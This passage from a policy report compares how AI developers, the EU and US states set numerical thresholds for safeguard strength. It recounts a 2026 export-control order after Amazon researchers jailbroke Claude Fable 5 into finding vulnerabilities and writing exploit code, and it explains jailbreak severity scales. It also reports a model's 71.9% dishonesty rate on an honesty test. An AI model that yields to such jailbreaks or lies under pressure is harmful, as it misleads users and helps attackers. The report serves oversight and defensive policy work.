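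In 2026, the NRC gave the plants more control. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), its staff argued that the words "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. They also noted that simulations and pauses can distort the outcome. They proposed that a failed exercise no longer count as a finding in itself, and that plants could write their own scenarios for the NRC to approve. This would cut the NRC's preparation from 96 staff hours to 32. They also planned to evaluate an industry-designed scoring method that would limit how difficult a scenario could be. The staff acknowledged that the changes might make oversight look less direct and plants less accountable.

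In April, the commissioners approved the new approach to outcomes and the larger role for plants (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). They went further than the staff by deciding that, after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will only observe a single exercise that the plant conducts. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that NRC-led exercises will end by 2028. The list of parts in the grading manual that the NRC (2026) issued in July omits the one on force-on-force exercises, so the automatic Green finding has probably gone as well. A safety advocate quoted by Oil & Gas 360 called the end of NRC-led exercises a failure of the government's duty to protect the public.

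The industry had asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises, even though failing one brought only the lowest grade of finding. AI developers would have far more to lose from a failed test, so they would probably press harder for control over the goals, the attackers and the difficulty. A legislature that wants an independent test should write into the statute who chooses the attackers and who sets the attack budget. If it leaves those choices to the regulator, a later administration could hand them to the companies without a legislative vote.

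### Red-team tests of European banks

European banks undergo simulated cyberattacks under TIBER-EU, a framework in which testers imitate the real attackers that a particular bank is likely to face. The outcome "is not a pass or fail", according to *What is TIBER-EU?* from the European Central Bank (ECB). Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), the bank manages the test, one provider supplies intelligence about likely attackers, red-team testers carry out the attacks, and a public authority monitors the process.

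Tests without a pass mark can still be compulsory. DORA, an EU law on digital resilience in finance, requires the significant banks that the ECB identifies to undergo them, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* explains. A bank that can't fail the test has less reason to choose weak attackers or hide its weaknesses from them. But without a pass mark, a regulator has no automatic way to stop a company that ignores the findings.

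An AI law could use both kinds of test. Attackers with full knowledge of the safeguards would first run an unscored test and report everything they found to the developer. After the 90-day repair period from the earlier version of the rule, a team chosen by the regulator would run the scored test with new goals. Only the scored result could trigger restrictions on training, so the developer would benefit from helping the first team find as much as possible.

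## Thresholds in developers' frameworks and in AI law

Existing thresholds for AI models measure the computation used in training, what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. The example rule combines the first three. Developers and legislatures have set many thresholds for computation and capability but have rarely put a number on safeguards. The developer that came closest to the example rule has since dropped its figure.

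### xAI's two figures

That developer is xAI, the maker of Grok (FAR.AI's report uses its newer name, SpaceXAI). In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test. The restricted queries came from an internal benchmark xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

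xAI's threshold of one in 20 equals the 5% cut-off in the example rule, but it applied to deployment, not training. xAI also chose the queries, ran the test and decided what to do about the result. Its framework didn't specify how many queries to use or how many times to try each, so the same model could pass or fail depending on how xAI ran the test.

Critics also objected that the framework did not specify whether the queries included jailbreaks. FAR.AI's later results suggest that this matters a lot, because on its chemical and biological goals Grok 4.5 would have met xAI's condition easily with plain requests but missed it by a wide margin against a universal jailbreak. The model card for Grok 4, an earlier model, did cover jailbreaks and reported answer rates of 0% or 1% on harmful queries. The rate was 14% on AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out harmful tasks as agents, so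 xAI's own results fell on both sides of the 5% threshold.

xAI used the MASK condition to judge the risk of losing control of a model. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it promises mammoths in that role but denies their existence when asked neutrally. This is a reasonable test of whether a model puts honesty above its instructions, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would resist human control. The 50% limit was also very lenient.

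Even so, xAI exceeded the threshold the week after publishing the framework, when it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% according to its model card. xAI argued in the card that the risk was low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and people would use it for coding, not as a general assistant. Both arguments may be sound, but the framework had no exception for weaker models or coding models. A threshold that a company can waive whenever it finds a good reason is closer to a guideline than a trigger.

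Both figures were still in the version of 30 December 2025, in which xAI (2025) renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. They are absent from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. In the newer version, xAI (2026) promises to assess each risk with a margin of safety and to reach "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The June version also added a commitment to continue developing a model only if xAI judges the risks acceptable. The numerical conditions in earlier versions had applied only to deployment, and xAI dropped them at about the time it added this commitment. No version has included a numerical condition on training like the one in the example rule.

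### How developers define dangerous capability

Most developers start with capability thresholds. METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, and every policy in its original August 2024 comparison used such thresholds. The definitions usually describe a kind of harm and who the model could help to cause it.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use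 it. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones.

None of these definitions includes a test score. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more numerical. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research by AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, larger computers and better methods each improve training threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double speed would give 9 × 9, or 81. Thresholds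 based on capability can also be imprecise. Anthropic revised this one in both April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. A threshold of this kind could serve as the lower capability threshold proposed earlier for restricting training.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both placed the burden of proof on the developer when the evidence is unclear, as the "developer proves" version of the example rule does. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*,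 2026).

### When safeguards are good enough

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to judge its safeguards, and all three companies use qualitative criteria to do so.

Google asks whether the safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It counts the refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks as evidence, since together they may imply that attackers are unlikely to succeed. It also weighs how widely it will release the model and how often people try to misuse such models. Google reasons that its own release adds less risk if another company already offers a similar model with weaker protections, so it considers that too.

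This last consideration gives Google a reason to accept weaker safeguards when a competitor's are weak, whereas under FAR.AI's standard, a competitor's strong safeguards are a reason to demand more from everyone else. Suppose that Google's model has an attack success rate of 7% and an equally capable competitor's model has one of 60%. A determined attacker would probably use the competitor's model, so the added harm from Google's may be small. But if each company reasons this way, all of them can settle at a rate that none would accept if it were the only developer.

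OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, approves of the general approach to misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

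Anthropic recommends that developers give a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The developer would probably need to show that it is hard to "reliably" and "sustainably" get around its measures with jailbreaks. At the second weapons threshold, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

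An attack success rate can miss what these two adverbs describe. Suppose a test finds one universal jailbreak, and the developer blocks it within a day. The test records a serious failure, but an attacker planning a project of several months could not have relied on it. A second model might have a lower attack success rate but take six weeks to repair, which would help the attacker more. But outsiders can't easily check whether an argument is "strong". If three experts each need 40 hours to jailbreak a model, one reader may consider the safeguards adequate and another may not, and the policy doesn't settle which is right.

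Anthropic's plans for its own models include one comparison that resembles a measurable standard. The company promises to keep its filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for content that a written set of rules forbids. This fixed baseline guards against risk creep, but attackers improve over time. If the original filters once stopped 98% of attacks and now stop 85%, new filters could match them and still let through 15%. A regulator would also need a published test to use the baseline.

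According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic undertook in February 2026 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It considered the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Hundreds of people took part in those bounties, so the comparison is demanding, although Anthropic judged the result itself. A regulator could define how strong an attacker must be, without fixing a number of hours, by requiring every official red team to match a public bounty on the same model.

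### When a framework can hold up training

Google's framework contrasts most clearly with the example rule. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing it to outsiders. The framework expressly exempts internal use and further development from that requirement. However, Google must adequately protect the model's weights before developing it further as well as before releasing it. For chemical, biological and cyber misuse, the framework recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google can accept weaker protection if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

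OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This requirement helps explain why Astra's possible Critical rating mattered to training in August 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI responded by strengthening safeguards throughout training. In the news article *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% and reports that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework.

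Anthropic once had the broadest commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The second version kept this principle. The May 2025 revision of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the stronger safeguards even for storing a model that had crossed the relevant threshold.

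Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining whether it considers the risks of its models justified by their benefits.

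The current policy still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
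- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has poor safeguards or keeps them secret. The promises also don't cover a model that could help with a biological weapon but has not crossed the research threshold, however easily attackers can jailbreak it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, and it delayed a training run in November 2026 though it wasn't bound to. But outsiders can't predict such decisions from a test result.

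The collective action argument is much weaker against a law that covers all the leading companies, since none would lose ground to the others by obeying it, though foreign competitors remain a problem. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is for third parties to oversee every relevant developer and decide which safety arguments are adequate, but it doesn't propose a fixed cut-off for them to apply.

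The developer from the first section has an attack success rate of 7% and plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. If its flagship had reached only Google's misuse level or OpenAI's High level, it could start the run, though Google's framework would require it to protect the weights. At OpenAI's Critical level, it would need adequate safeguards during development, and a 7% rate might or might not show that its safeguards were adequate. In each case, the rate would be evidence but would not decide the outcome by itself.

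### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

According to GovAI, the frameworks have served as a foundation for the main frontier AI laws, including the EU AI Act. These laws mostly use computation to determine which models they cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the example rule. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses "systemic risk", though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The example rule would always allow a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, but the resulting model would exceed the EU's threshold.

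Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through documented adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Red teaming is therefore compulsory, but the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. The website that treated a rate above 5% as a warning sign was applying Article 9, which covers high-risk AI systems and is separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

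The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can use voluntarily to show that they meet these duties, comes closer to a limit on training. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to proceed with development, sale or use only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. xAI's June 2026 framework follows this procedure almost word for word. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and makes the judgment itself. One signatory could therefore stop training at an attack success rate of 7% while another continued, and both might be following the Code.

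The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which is large even compared with the cost of delaying a model. But these powers mainly concern the European market, and the Act doesn't expressly allow the Commission to halt a training run. A developer could withdraw a weak model from Europe and continue to train its successor, which is the reverse of what the original example rule would do.

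### State laws and federal proposals

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

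SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from developing or storing a model, as well as from deploying it. But the law doesn't prescribe a red-team test or a minimum level of protection, and it gives no official the power to stop training. Developers must describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, choose protections and use outside evaluators, but they set the standards themselves.

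Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. xAI wrote its December framework to comply with the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after the framework's date. While that version remained in force, deploying a model that answered 5% or more of restricted queries would presumably have violated state law. This safeguard threshold therefore probably had some legal force in California for a few months, although it governed deployment and applied to only one company.

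Whatever xAI's reason for dropping the figures, a law of this kind gives developers a motive to avoid them, because a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that a company's overall judgment was wrong than that it exceeded a number. Developers can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic deals with SB 53's specific thresholds in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond current law. A regulator may therefore find the stricter voluntary promises harder to enforce than the legal ones.

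New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban set no percentage threshold and would have allowed training to continue. Amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law requires frameworks, disclosure and incident reports within 72 hours, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

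A federal law could go further: the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development, but only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors without people), and measures to pace frontier development generally. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he wants the risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, and government agencies or independent organisations to run mandatory tests.

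Mandatory tests by outsiders could produce the attack success rate that the example rule depends on. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and his speed limits address a different danger. Anthropic's first step is to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Completing a model triggers this restriction on development, regardless of how the model performs in a red-team test.

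The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his five elements as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, which would let a federal law override state laws. A preemptive federal law with weak duties could cancel California's penalty for breaking a published framework, one of the few legal consequences that a safeguard threshold already has.

### The thresholds compared

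The table groups the thresholds by what they measure. The last column shows whether crossing one can stop a developer from training.

| Threshold | What it measures | What crossing it requires | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | Computation | Evaluation, red teaming, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No express power to stop it; signatories of the Code must judge the risk acceptable before they proceed |
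| California's SB 53, 10^26 operations | Computation, with revenue for the heavier duties | A published framework, disclosure and incident reports | None |
| Google, critical level for misuse | Capability | Security for the weights; adequate safeguards before external release | Only through the security condition |
| OpenAI, High | Capability | Adequate safeguards before deployment | None from the safeguard requirement |
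| OpenAI, Critical | Capability | Adequate safeguards during development | Can stop it, if OpenAI judges the safeguards inadequate |
| Anthropic, weapons thresholds | Capability | Planned protections and a published account of the risk | No fixed duty to delay |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Capability, plus the position of competitors | A strong safety argument, or protections as good as competitors' | Delay in two defined situations |
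| xAI, 1 in 20 restricted queries (2025) | Safeguard strength | No deployment at or above the limit | None |
| China's standard, 95% refusal | Safeguard strength | Changes to make the service comply | None |
| xAI, 1 in 2 on MASK (2025) | Model behaviour | No deployment at or above the limit | None |
| Example rule | Capability and safeguard strength, with computation setting its scope | Restricted use in the affected field, then repair and a retest | Stops large runs after 90 days |

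The numerical thresholds for safeguards and behaviour do not affect training, and the conditions that can stop training depend on a company's judgment. The example rule would be new because crossing a numerical safeguard threshold would directly require a company to stop training.

### Why safeguard strength remains a matter of judgment

One reason to assess capability first is that safeguards matter only if the model has dangerous capabilities. Capability also changes less from day to day. A developer can replace a filter overnight, and a new jailbreak can raise the attack success rate just as quickly, but neither changes the underlying model's capabilities. Capability is therefore a more natural basis for a decision that takes months to carry out, such as building a secure data centre. This doesn't explain why the second step, judging the safeguards, should have no numerical threshold.

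Developers say that tests go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic dropped two figures from its evaluation method: a rule about using 1% of computation to bring out a model's abilities, and a sixfold buffer between a model and a dangerous capability. It had found that new research could make specific methods obsolete and that the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It later gave up fixed lists of required protections for future models, calling them "overly rigid". The frameworks also change often. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four between May 2024 and April 2026. A legislature could hardly amend a statute that often, so the statute would have to leave the details of the test to a regulator that can revise them.

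Circumstances also affect how much protection is enough. An attack success rate of 7% might be tolerable in a trial with 50 vetted scientists and unacceptable in a free app with a hundred million users. A single threshold can't account for this difference without a long list of exceptions. Google's factors account for it better, and Google acknowledges in its framework that assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

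Developers also have an interest in flexibility. A company that has promised to use its judgment can look at the test result, the competition and the cost of delay before deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient. Painter proposes the opposite, that companies should commit themselves before they know the result. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 suggests that a company may not keep even to a written numerical threshold once a product is ready, unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

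These objections are weaker against a law than against a company's policy. A regulator can update the test every year, set different limits for trials and public products, and apply them to every developer at once. Relying on judgment doesn't avoid the problem of measurement either, because someone still has to decide whether the evidence shows that attackers are unlikely to get through, and that decision is harder to check.

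A legislature that isn't ready to set a limit on attack success rates could require developers to set their own. Each framework would have to state the highest rate at which the company would release a model or start a large training run, along with the attack budget, the judge and the number of goals used in the test. California, which penalizes developers for failing to follow their published frameworks, could then enforce a specific limit. Some developers would choose an easy test or a generous limit, so the law would also need to require them to publish enough detail for outsiders to compare the figures, and to give notice before changing them.

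## The 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and the severity scales that followed

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on one of them. The controls lasted 18 days. This is the one known case of a government restricting a frontier model after a jailbreak report, and it involved no numerical threshold. The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was prompted Anthropic to draft a scale for grading jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum published a similar one in November.

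### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped red-team Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

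Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, found something narrower. Its researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials on 11 June, according to the Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which summarises reporting by Fortune and Politico. The government had reportedly asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

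Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm the next day. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's role. The letter placed both models under export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company says the government cited national security authorities but did not specify its concern.

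CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A company that already verified nationality could have continued to serve Americans. The restriction's reach therefore depended on identity checks, which are unrelated to how well a model resists jailbreaks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells AI developers to consider whether they need such checks.

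Earlier US restrictions of this kind had applied to chips and the equipment for making them. The IT news site Techzine called the order the first time anyone had limited the availability of a leading language model. The order restricted access, not training. It may have slowed Anthropic's research by shutting foreign staff out of the company's best models, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the order would have stopped the company from training a successor.

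### Two views of the bypass

The letter gave no details, so outsiders must infer the government's case from other statements. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order, according to a Tom's Hardware report cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 12 June statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

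The wider security concern is easier to document. Ten days after the order, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defence within months (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*). The US cyber defence agency, CISA, had recently cut government officials' deadline for dealing with serious vulnerabilities to three days. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that reached those abilities through Fable 5 would have made them available to the public, when Anthropic had reserved them for vetted partners.

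Anthropic denies that the jailbreak did this. In its tests, many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested (it names eight), including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic calls Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak, one that only reaches the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

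These tests are good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak's limits, because a method demonstrated on easy vulnerabilities might also work on hard ones that nobody tried. Anthropic says that this jailbreak exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Techzine's commentators also considered the bypass minor, though they acknowledged knowing few specifics. The published evidence favours Anthropic's view, but officials who had only the report could not have been sure of it on 12 June.

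Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had apparently used, arguing that recalling models over a narrow potential jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A proof published the same month supports part of this argument. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If any jailbreak is enough to restrict a model, officials can therefore restrict any model they choose. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

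### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, and Fable 5 returned the next day. News reports describe the interruption as lasting from two to three weeks.

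By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It also made several commitments to the government:

- early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
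- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. This implies a success rate below 1% and is the closest thing to an attack success rate in the case. But it covers only one known technique, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such figures can be very misleading once attackers adapt. Neither the order nor its lifting depended on a published cut-off, so another developer couldn't learn from the case what result would keep its model available.

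The new classifier introduced in the repair flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and some users complained that Fable 5 now blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against what it considered routine defensive work. The order may have affected competitors too. Techzine reported on 1 July that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the case, was releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

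### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that companies and governments had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

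To rate a jailbreak, assessors score it on four axes, as Anthropic describes:

1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a human expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
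2. **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0.

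If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level, which they may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if developers can't fix the jailbreak soon, if it becomes worse in combination with other weaknesses, or if a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself.

Anthropic's own example concerns Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating because the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak used to do the same thing today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the gain is zero.

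The appendix also includes examples less tied to past events. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would be rated CJS-4. Help with a harmless, tutorial-style version of a common database attack would be rated CJS-0.

The discoverability score could encourage developers to improve their ratings by getting researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements, because a confidential jailbreak scores lower than a public one. Confidentiality reduces the immediate risk but does not repair the model, and another attacker may find the same weakness.

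### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

Anthropic did not name OpenAI as a partner, and Techzine warned that a scale written by one developer could become industry rules that favour that developer. The Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework covers jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards and is meant to help developers decide which weaknesses to fix first, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

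The framework closely resembles Anthropic's scale. It gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, the first two for severity and the last two for likelihood. The table follows the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Roughly what a model without safeguards could do |
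| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to guide the model | A novice can get an automated result with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The combined scores give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for that rating. Addition alone would produce strange rankings. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three measures, for a total of 10. Another scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for scope and 0 on the rest, for a total of 5. The first helps novices do slightly more than they already could, while the second gives a skilled and well-funded team nearly everything the model can do. A legislature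 worried about catastrophes would probably care more about the second. Under the Forum's approach, the first jailbreak's low capability gain should limit its rating.

As on Anthropic's scale, the baseline shifts as public tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain this year may score 0 in 2028. The Forum stresses that a 0 means only that the developer can handle the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security procedures, and that the jailbreak may still be harmful. The Forum is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime, so lawmakers could not sensibly adopt it yet.

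The shifting baseline makes sense for a company deciding what to repair first, but it could weaken a legal trigger. If one developer released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models would give attackers little extra, and the severity ratings of those jailbreaks would fall. A statute could partly avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with what other tools can do with their safeguards intact. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 would still hold under that stricter comparison, because Anthropic says other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass. An open-weight model with the same abilities and no effective safeguards would still lower the ratings, but attackers would then have a real alternative.

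### What each measure would have said about Fable 5

Amazon's report, as Anthropic describes it, contained a few successes but no attack success rate (ASR). If a cyber test had 300 goals, and the bypass achieved three of them while no other attack worked, the ASR would be 1% and Fable 5 would pass the example rule. The ASR could even be 0% if experts had excluded those three goals from the test on the grounds that any model can fulfil them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but FAR.AI ran its tests partly or wholly after the June repair.

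By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same work, so the bypass would rate CJS-0. If it had exposed abilities that only Mythos 5 has, the capability gain would have been high, and the final level could have been high too. Both sides could have used the scale to decide what to test, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself. Officials could have given the same tasks to several weaker models before deciding whether to keep the restriction. They could probably have done this in a few days, although Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review the whole report.

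In this case, both measures would probably have supported leaving Fable 5 available, but in other cases they would lead to different decisions. The following examples are invented, and each uses a test with 300 cyber goals.

| What the testers find | ASR | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|
| One bypass achieves 3 goals, all within reach of weaker models | 1% | None |
| One bypass achieves 3 goals, including the discovery of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software | 1% | High or critical |
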